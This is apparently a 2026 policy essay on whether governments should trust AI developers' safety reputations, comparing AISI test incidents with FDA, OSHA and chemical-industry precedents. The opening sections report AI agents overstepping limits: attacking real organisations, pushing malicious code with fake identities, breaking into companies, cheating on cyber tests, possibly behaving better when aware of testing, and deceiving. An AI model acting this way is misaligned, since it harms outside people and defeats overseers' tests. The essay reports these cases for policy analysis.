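AISI's own tests that July offer the most direct comparison between two developers' models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of any resulting harm.

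In AISI's tests, Mythos 5, from the developer best known for caution, misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), while its rival's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved in one of 35 (3%). This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files behind for others, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible to complete within the rules, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. These problems do not fully excuse Mythos 5, which sometimes behaved in the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

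AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise as a simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the results were similar for other developers' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 and acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations.

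Newer Claude models did better, but it isn't clear how much credit Anthropic should get. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models had improved through better training or had simply become more aware of being tested. If awareness is the explanation, the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. AISI (2026) concludes that, whichever explanation is right, a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

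CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported similar cases at other developers. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

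### When restraint cost something

The record also includes decisions that are hard to explain if developers' stated values are only for show. On 30 November 2026, in the essay that announced the pause in general releases, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment first. No law required the delay, and he said no incident had prompted it.

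Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company will know more when it starts training.

That estimate bears on whether the delay makes the world safer. A government that wants to know whether Anthropic acts on its values should care more about what the delay costs the company. Economists say a firm sends a costly signal of its intentions when it does something that would be too expensive for a firm without those intentions. Six weeks without a new model in training is a real cost for a company under this much competitive pressure, though perhaps not a prohibitive one. Anthropic had also filed to go public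 five weeks earlier, and a reputation for responsibility may help a company that is about to sell shares.

OpenAI, which has a weaker reputation for caution, made comparable decisions in the same autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

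Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in safety might have held it back for fear of complaints and lawsuits. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision looks like good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that was dangerous to others and very popular with customers.

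### What can an official predict?

An official who used Anthropic's stated values to forecast its decisions in early 2026 would not have predicted the weakened scaling policy it published on 24 February, but would have predicted its public refusal of the Pentagon's terms two days later.

One explanation is that Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles more readily than it will give up its place among the leading developers. Its limits on military use risked losing a customer, whereas a unilateral pause could have let its rivals get ahead. The November delay fits this pattern because it is probably too short to change who is ahead. If so, a government could rely on Anthropic to turn down some lucrative work, but should not rely on it to stop a race. However, a pattern found after the fact in only three decisions may not hold for the next one.

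The break-ins are even less useful for choosing between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both say a great deal about safety, while Meta has a much weaker reputation for it, and all three had an incident. To find out whether a safety-first mission makes a break-in less likely, someone would need to compare developers that had incidents with developers that ran the same kinds of test and had none. There may be no developers in the second group among the best-known American ones.

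Counting each developer's incidents would not solve the problem, because companies differ in how hard they look for them. Anthropic found its four cases by going through its own records, and found the January one only while collecting material for METR. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have appeared safer. The number of incidents also depends on how many risky tests a company runs and how well its contractors configure them.

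Developers differ more visibly in what they disclose after an incident. Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most and corrected its first account. It also agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks that covers records from outside the dates of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information. OpenAI gave its outside investigators less time and a narrower remit. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents and is less technical than the report from Hugging Face, the victim. But OpenAI let outside investigators in before Anthropic did, and twice invited them back when they needed more data. Anthropic was able to learn from that experience when it negotiated its own agreement. A government might reasonably expect a developer that stresses safety to be more open after an accident, but so far the evidence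 for this is a comparison of two companies over one summer.

A company's values are also a poor guide to the risk its models pose, because that risk can vary a lot from one model to another. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models made under the same company mission, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

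A separate analysis by AISI supports the same conclusion. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, and the more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model strongly influences whether it cheats. A company that cares about safety may well make better training choices on average, but officials would still have to test each model to find out whether it had. An official who wanted a cautious model in July 2026 and relied on the maker's reputation could have picked the model that behaved worst in AISI's exercise.

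## What happened when regulators rewarded firms for a safety culture?

Regulators in older industries have also had to decide how much to trust a company and how much to check its products. American officials tested a trust-based approach to medical software for five years and have used one for workplace safety since 1982. The chemical industry set up its own scheme in 1989, and two researchers later compared pollution from firms in the scheme with pollution from other firms.

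### Precertifying software companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges medical devices one at a time, under a system that Congress created in 1976. Software fits that system badly because developers may update it many times a year. In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could judge the developer first. A company with a "robust culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter review of each product and would then monitor how its products performed in use. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) describes this as approving products based on "how much regulators trust the manufacturer".

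The FDA included only nine companies because an American agency generally needs permission from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies for the same information.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how officials judged companies against "excellence principles", which included patient safety, product quality and responsibility for cybersecurity. On cybersecurity, for example, they wanted to know how a company identified threats, told others about them and developed countermeasures. They looked for evidence in twelve areas of a company's work, from leadership and staffing to risk management, testing and the control of outside suppliers.

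Officials visited some companies and appraised others remotely. They talked to staff in engineering, clinical work, customer service and human resources. They asked which figures the company tracked, such as complaints, defects and "rollbacks", in which a developer withdraws an update and restores the previous version. The FDA collected 250 such indicators and measures from the pilot, public comments and published research. It found these figures more informative than a company's written procedures.

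The companies also differed in how they used their figures. Some could show that staff followed the documented process. Others could show that they collected safety data, and the most mature could give an example of the data leading them to improve a device. An official reading an AI developer's safety framework could usefully ask for a similar example.

The appraisals were often too vague to support a regulatory decision. The first ones had no set criteria because the FDA had not wanted to fix them too early. Officials also went back to old applications to see whether an appraisal summary could replace some of the usual software documents. They concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report they could examine themselves. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail "prompted more questions than they answered".

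### Why the pilot ended

No company in the pilot was excused from the ordinary review. The FDA planned to run a mock version of the shorter process alongside the normal one and compare the results. In 2018 three senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had complained that the agency was exceeding its powers. According to Citeline's opinion piece *Digital Health Precertification*, the FDA responded by tying the pilot to De Novo, an existing route for new kinds of device, and this left few products to test.

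De Novo also created a legal problem, because the conditions the FDA sets when it approves a device by this route apply to later devices that are substantially equivalent. If the FDA had written conditions for a company it trusted, competitors it had never appraised could have used them too. The FDA also couldn't make participants provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a lot, but in such different forms that officials struggled to develop a consistent method.

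The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It said it would need new legislation. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* complains that the agency gave no details of the regulatory framework it wanted.

The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, a limit that new powers would not have removed. It found these checks particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk devices could go on sale after a company appraisal alone. The most capable AI models are novel and risky, so the FDA's experience gives little support for excusing them from individual testing.

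The pilot did produce some evidence for assessing companies. Much of what developers submit for each product describes company-wide practices, which a regulator could check once. Brendan O'Leary, a senior FDA official quoted in pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*, said companies with good systems for continually testing and releasing software could "fix problems faster when they happen". But no product came to market through the shorter process, so nobody knows whether trusted companies' products would have harmed fewer patients.

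### A label for chemical companies

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, lasted long enough for researchers to measure its results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to accept them. Because the scheme was private, a member could hope for a better reputation but not for lighter regulation.

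The codes required companies to take certain steps but didn't set the results they had to achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a programme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

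King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reports the plants filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

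Suppose a plant emits 120 units when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 110, but similar plants emit 85. The plant has gone from 20 units above the norm to 25, so its relative performance has worsened even though it pollutes less. This measure stops a company from taking credit for industry-wide improvements.

King and Lenox found that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was not statistically significant under a stricter method that accounts for lasting differences between firms. Their data therefore give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it down. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept about their previous pace. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders may have put more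 pressure on companies without the Responsible Care label.

### Who joins first?

A label can appeal most to firms that need to hide poor performance. Suppose two chemical firms can join a scheme at the same cost, and nobody checks what they do afterwards. The dirtier firm gains much more from joining because it expects lawsuits and hostile inspectors and wants to look like everyone else, while the cleaner firm already has a good name. Economists call this adverse selection. If the public realises what is happening, the label loses its value and the cleaner firms may leave.

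King and Lenox found that in 1990 members polluted more than comparable firms and were more often in dirty parts of the industry. This doesn't clearly show that the label attracted them, because the association was more than a century old and imposed the scheme on its existing members, so many of the dirtier firms had presumably joined for other reasons. The researchers also found no later rush of dirty firms to join or of clean firms to leave. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name.

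A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a firm has joined. If the label relieves outside pressure, the firm has less reason to make an effort. Moral hazard fits the members' slow improvement better than adverse selection does, although the data can't show what managers were thinking.

A defender of the scheme, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said the industry had later tightened it by replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they don't show whether these changes worked.

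### Exempting safe workplaces from inspection

The closest precedent for favouring a careful AI developer is the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. Since 1982 OSHA has exempted approved worksites from routine inspections, though it still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

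To get in, an employer needs a working safety system, not just a statement of values. The system must involve staff, find and control hazards, and train people to avoid them. The employer's injury rate must also have been below the industry average in at least one of the last three years. OSHA then sends a team of about three to five people for roughly four days to check records, interview workers and walk through the site. It reviews sites at the highest level, Star, every three to five years.

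The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that OSHA was much better at letting sites in than at removing them. The programme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and the national office gave each region targets for approving new ones. GAO examined 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five withdrew, and OSHA put five on probation for a year. It left 17 in the programme until their next scheduled review and had not finished investigating the other three. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after OSHA cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

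At 12% of sites, at least one three-year average injury rate was above the industry average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. The figures were also unreliable. GAO found that 35% of the sites with data had discrepancies between what they reported and what OSHA's own visitors had noted. Some employees said that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure them not to report injuries. If they were right, the programme was making the injury rates that OSHA used to judge sites less accurate.

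Four years later, the Labor Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, found many of the same problems. It reported in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) that 157 of 1,834 sites had injury rates above their industry's average. Another 79 had stayed in the programme after OSHA cited them for serious, wilful or repeated violations. OSHA's policy allowed a site with high injury rates to remain for up to six years, because officials waited three or four years to establish the problem and then gave the site two more to fix it. OSHA also tracked the programme in at least 11 databases that didn't match, so it could not say exactly how many sites were taking part.

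OSHA accepted the auditor's recommendations but disputed that a site with above-average injuries must be failing its workers. This objection is reasonable, because a few accidents can change a small site's injury rate a lot. The auditor's figures also imply that about 87% of sites had neither problem. But OSHA was offering these employers less inspection because they were supposed to be exemplary, and being no worse than average is a low standard for an exemplary employer.

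### The evidence in favour

OSHA's more recent figures can't show whether the programme made sites safer, because sites need low injury rates to join. According to OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, injury rates at 1,006 non-construction sites were on average 53% below those of their industries, and 479 sites recorded no injuries. GAO criticised OSHA in 2009 for not comparing participating sites with similar ones outside the programme, and the 2024 evaluation still doesn't make that comparison.

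Better evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety. Certification bodies certified companies that met it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certified American workplaces with similar ones and compared how their injuries changed. The workplaces that sought certification were already safer than comparable ones, which is the opposite of adverse selection. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%.

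*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* examines a scheme that pays employers as they put safety measures in place. The study reports some evidence of fewer injuries, but only among certain kinds of firm.

These results are a good reason not to dismiss company-wide standards. OHSAS 18001 dealt with procedures, much as Responsible Care did, and it still seems to have helped. The results are weaker evidence about exempting firms from inspection, because the certificate did not in itself exempt employers.

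OSHA has meanwhile kept adding rewards. Its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), in force since June, creates an "Elite" level for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years and meet other criteria. A long record is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence if OSHA was slow to remove sites from the program during those years.

### Rewarding cooperation and punishing its absence

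*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument for treating cooperative companies more gently. It argues that a regulator should start with persuasion and become tougher if the company doesn't respond, rather than trust every company or punish every fault. The regulator might begin with advice, then issue a formal warning, then a fine, and finally suspend the company's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite picture these steps as a pyramid because the regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom often and the severe ones at the top rarely. When the company improves, the regulator should move back down.

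Under this approach, a company earns gentle treatment through its actions rather than its values, and loses it when it stops cooperating. The threat of the harshest penalties matters even if the regulator seldom imposes them, since regulators can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". OSHA's threat was weak when it launched VPP. By Ayres and Braithwaite's count, it imposed no civil penalties above $100,000 during President Reagan's first term, but 57 in his second.

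The political scientist John Scholz used game theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. He argues that cooperation depends on suitable penalties, a regulator that both retaliates and forgives, and companies that care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skipping a safety test saves a company €10 million now. If the regulator finds out, it will supervise the company more closely for five years, which will cost the company €4 million a year, or €20 million in total. A company that expects to be caught is therefore better off running the test. But if the regulator has only a 40% chance of noticing, the expected cost falls to €8 million and cheating pays. It also pays if the company cares only about this year.

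Ayres and Braithwaite knew that regulators can become too friendly with the companies they oversee, so they proposed giving citizens' groups a role in oversight to prevent officials and companies from settling everything between themselves. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid became popular with officials partly because it supports the professional autonomy they want. That autonomy is useful when an inspector has to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate violation, but it also lets the inspector go easy on a company with a good reputation.

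Braithwaite later became more cautious about rewards. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), he argues that punishment is generally more useful to regulators and that companies tend to game a regulator's rewards. He thinks rewards can work when officials can easily measure the performance they want and the company is weak compared with the regulator and unable to subvert the rules. He makes an exception for praise and letters of recognition, which he considers fairly reliable ways to encourage compliance. On that view, a mayor's letter praising a careful developer is more defensible than an exemption from inspection.

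### What separated the better schemes

The scholar Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox explain that the institute was backed by the government's nuclear regulator. It twice gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association behind Responsible Care had no comparable threat to use against its members.

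In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded from research on industry schemes that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also assess compliance clearly and impartially, and let members revise the rules as circumstances change.

OSHA checked VPP sites from the beginning, so outside checks alone are not enough. A thorough visit could still miss what happened at a site over the next few years. Regional officials had targets for adding sites but no comparable pressure to remove them. The scheme would have been more convincing if a death or a run of bad figures had automatically suspended a site's exemption until OSHA had checked the site again.

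### How AI developers differ

OSHA is responsible for about 8.6 million worksites, which gives it a practical reason to exempt some employers. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a properly funded regulator could examine all of them. It would still need scarce experts but would have much less reason to exempt the developers it trusts.

The AI industry has few companies, so it looks more like nuclear power than chemicals, and the companies may find it easier to monitor one another. But King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers are racing each other, which makes them less likely to meet Scholz's condition that a company must value its future relations with the regulator over a quick gain.

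Safety performance is also harder to measure in AI. Chemical plants had to report their emissions, and employers could compare their injuries with published averages. AI has no equivalent figure for dangerous behaviour, and developers' incident counts are not comparable. The most serious accidents may be so rare that a developer could have a clean record for years without being safe.

The leading developers are also not weak compared with the governments that oversee them. Britain has had to lobby for access to American models, whereas OSHA never needed a favour from the warehouses it inspected. A developer that controls something a government badly wants is better placed to bargain over its treatment. This is one of the situations in which Braithwaite would expect rewards to fail.

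AI developers already practise part of what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own safety rules, a public body approves them, and the state steps in if the company fails to enforce them. Most developers' safety frameworks lack public approval, and even under the European code of practice each developer sets its own risk levels. A regulator could use enforced self-regulation to hold different developers to different rules, but only if it was willing to reject weak rules.

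Finally, a judgement about an AI company goes out of date quickly. The FDA wanted to appraise companies because software changes too fast for slow product reviews. That argument applies to AI too, but it assumes that a company's good habits carry over from one product to the next. Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved much worse in the company's own simulation than its successor, Mythos 5.1. If a regulator had approved the company once and then waited three to five years to reassess it, as OSHA does with its best worksites, Anthropic would have released both models under the same approval.

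## What does favour do to incentives and competition?

A company that expects a reward for making a safety commitment has a reason to make one even if it is not careful. Favour can therefore make these commitments less reliable as evidence for the officials who grant it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, starting with job applicants.

### How a costly signal works

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one 1. Education doesn't improve anyone's work, but each unit costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker 0.5.

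Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25, which is better than a wage of 1. The unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. The employer can now tell them apart, even though neither has learned anything useful.

This works only because education costs the better worker less. If it cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

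A safety commitment can work in the same way. A developer might, for example, promise to let outsiders test every model before release. A careful developer already does most of the work, so the promise costs it, say, 10. A careless one has to hire a testing team and delay its launches, so the promise costs it, say, 60.

| Value of the favour | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who signs |
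|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −55 | Nobody |
| 30 | 20 | −30 | Only the careful developer |
| 100 | 90 | 40 | Both |

A favour worth between 10 and 60 attracts the careful developer but not the careless one. Above 60 it attracts careless developers too, so a larger reward won't necessarily attract better companies. Spence noticed the same problem with education, which may stop being a signal if it pays so well that everyone invests heavily in it.

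Both developers can publish a mission statement with almost no effort or expense, so it doesn't distinguish them, however much favour is on offer. It can still become a standard requirement, because each company fears being the only one without it. Spence showed that a job market can end up with "stable prerequisites" of this kind, which everyone meets and from which the employer learns nothing.

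### What a signature tells an official

In practice, some careless developers sign and some careful ones don't, because companies' costs vary and some companies misjudge theirs. An official can only estimate how likely each type is to sign. Suppose 95 of 100 careful developers and 30 of 100 careless ones sign a commitment. Then 95 of the 125 signatories are careful, so a signature raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 76%.

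If the favour becomes so valuable that 90 of the careless developers sign, 95 of the 185 signatories are careful. The chance that a signatory is careful is then 51%, so the official learns almost nothing from the signature.

The share of developers who are careful also matters. If only one in five is, the more informative signature raises the chance that a signatory is careful from 20% to 44%, so a signatory is still more likely to be careless.

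An employer in Spence's model eventually learns how productive its workers are and corrects its beliefs. A government learns how safe developers are much more slowly, because a careless developer can go years without a serious accident. If the government buys only from signatories, it also learns little about how the others would have performed, so it could keep a mistaken belief indefinitely.

The comparison with job applicants is also limited because Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. The few leading AI developers deal with governments constantly. A developer that breaks a promise can lose future business, which gives some weight even to a promise that is easy to make. But a developer might behave well only until it would gain more from breaking a promise than it would lose from the damage to its reputation.

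### What Anthropic's refusal showed

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 cost much more than a mission statement does, but the company could lose the contract fairly comfortably. The existing agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put the company's annual revenue rate at $7 billion in October 2025, so the agreement was worth at most about 1.4% of that rate each year.

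The supply-chain-risk designation was the more serious consequence. Hegseth had threatened it before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knowingly risked losing other customers. Part of that loss continues under the September ruling, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

However, the refusal probably won Anthropic some business and goodwill. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and London's mayor invited the company to expand. If Anthropic expected these gains, the refusal is a weaker signal, because a company with no objection to military surveillance might also give up one contract to win many consumers. But Anthropic could hardly have known how the public would react, and the threatened penalty was far more certain. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cared about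 its two limits, or at least about being seen to keep them.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is much weaker evidence of skill at safety than of conviction. Spence points out that a signal can reveal one ability and not another, because only one of them may make the signal easier to send. Strong convictions made it easier for a company to refuse the Pentagon, but skilled test engineers did not. Later that year Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had let its models break into real systems. An official could admire the refusal and still have good reason to inspect the company's test environments.

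### Does favour start a race to the top?

Supporters of favour might not mind if careless developers sign too, as long as signing makes them safer. In Spence's example, extra education is wasted because it adds nothing to a worker's output, whereas outside testing can find faults. If the favour is worth 100, signing no longer shows which developer is careful, but the favour has led the careless one to spend 60 on safeguards it would otherwise have skipped.

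The race-to-the-top argument is that when a developer adopts a safeguard and a government rewards that developer, rivals copy the safeguard so that they can compete. This conflicts with using favour to identify trustworthy companies, because a reward large enough to change how careless developers behave also makes them harder to recognise. Officials therefore have to know which result they want.

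Developers have copied one another's safety policies. OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first. They had several possible motives, including pressure from staff and the prospect of regulation. Government business may also have been a motive, but the order of publication can't show that it was.

The European code of practice is better evidence that an official reward can influence a reluctant company. xAI objected to the rest of the code but signed the safety chapter, which committed it to that chapter's duties. However, the reward was an easier way to prove compliance rather than a contract, and xAI might have adopted some of the same measures anyway to meet the AI Act.

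In the Pentagon dispute, the incentive worked against safety limits, because Anthropic lost the work by insisting on its limits and OpenAI won it by accepting the department's wording. Clear evidence of a race to the top would be a developer losing a bid because it lacked a particular safeguard, then adding that safeguard before bidding again.

Most of the favour governments have offered is probably too small to have this effect. A careless developer will not adopt a safeguard that costs 60 in order to get a photograph with a minister that is worth 5. Britain's memoranda promised no money, and the GOV.UK assistant began as an unpaid pilot. Access to a large market is a much stronger incentive.

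The incentive also depends on whether every developer can earn the reward. A prize for the most trusted company gives its nearest rival a reason to improve, but a company far behind may not bother. If the government rewards every developer that meets a published standard, each has a reason to meet it, but the reward gives them no reason to go further unless the government raises the standard from time to time.

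### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

A company with a reputation for safety may also influence the rules that it and its rivals must follow. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

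Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In the economist George Stigler's classic account, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulation of an industry is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Sacks was describing a version in which established companies support strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them.

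Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

A week after the accusation, Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal rules in their place. The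 Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, which suggests that support for state regulation went far beyond one company.

The revenue exemption is Amodei's best answer, because a law that small companies don't have to follow can hardly drive them out of business. His point about customers is weaker. Anthropic could sincerely want start-ups that pay to build products on Claude to prosper, and still benefit from rules that slow down start-ups training competing models.

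Sacks made a more specific objection in October 2026, about a draft federal safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and he predicted that it would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) also quotes his concession that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

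He has a point about that threshold, because computing power tends to get cheaper, so more companies can afford the same number of calculations every year. If the price halved every two years, for example, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and the law would treat a developer that spent $10 million then like one that spends $40 million now. A revenue threshold such as California's avoids this problem, though it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

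Sacks also objects to developers asking for government action in return for restraint. In September 2026, after leaving the czar's post, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He preferred to discipline developers through product liability rather than an approval regime. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

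That position avoids asking officials to judge a company's values, but it doesn't solve the problem Anthropic describes, in which one developer slows down and its rivals carry on. Sacks also had his own reasons to be suspicious of regulation, since venture capitalists often invest in the kind of company he said he was protecting. That doesn't make him wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its safety arguments wrong.

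### What research on capture has found

Experts have mostly worried that AI companies will secure weak rules or none at all, which is the opposite of what Sacks described. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees shared this worry, though most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using policy to limit competition.

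One of those three thought developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't found a way to make money from their products. That reason is now out of date. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a leading model costs a billion dollars. This argument is still somewhat persuasive, since a company that can raise a billion dollars can probably afford to write a safety framework.

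Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. If Anthropic persuaded California to adopt a good law, it would therefore have influenced the state without capturing it. But it is hard to decide which laws are good. The researchers' interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation.

In the interviews, one expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic is well placed to benefit from this because lawmakers have already drawn on company frameworks. The public may benefit too, if those practices are good.

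A reputation for safety can also help a company argue for softer rules. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use their own safety tests to steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. They cite Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in which Amodei gave the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". They don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. A company can give honest advice about the limits of its tests and still benefit if lawmakers follow it.

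AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly criticises the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, seeing them as evidence that the government had let industry expertise lead. It contrasts them with much of the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047. But a government with few specialists of its own needs outside expertise, and testing agreements at least give officials direct experience of the models.

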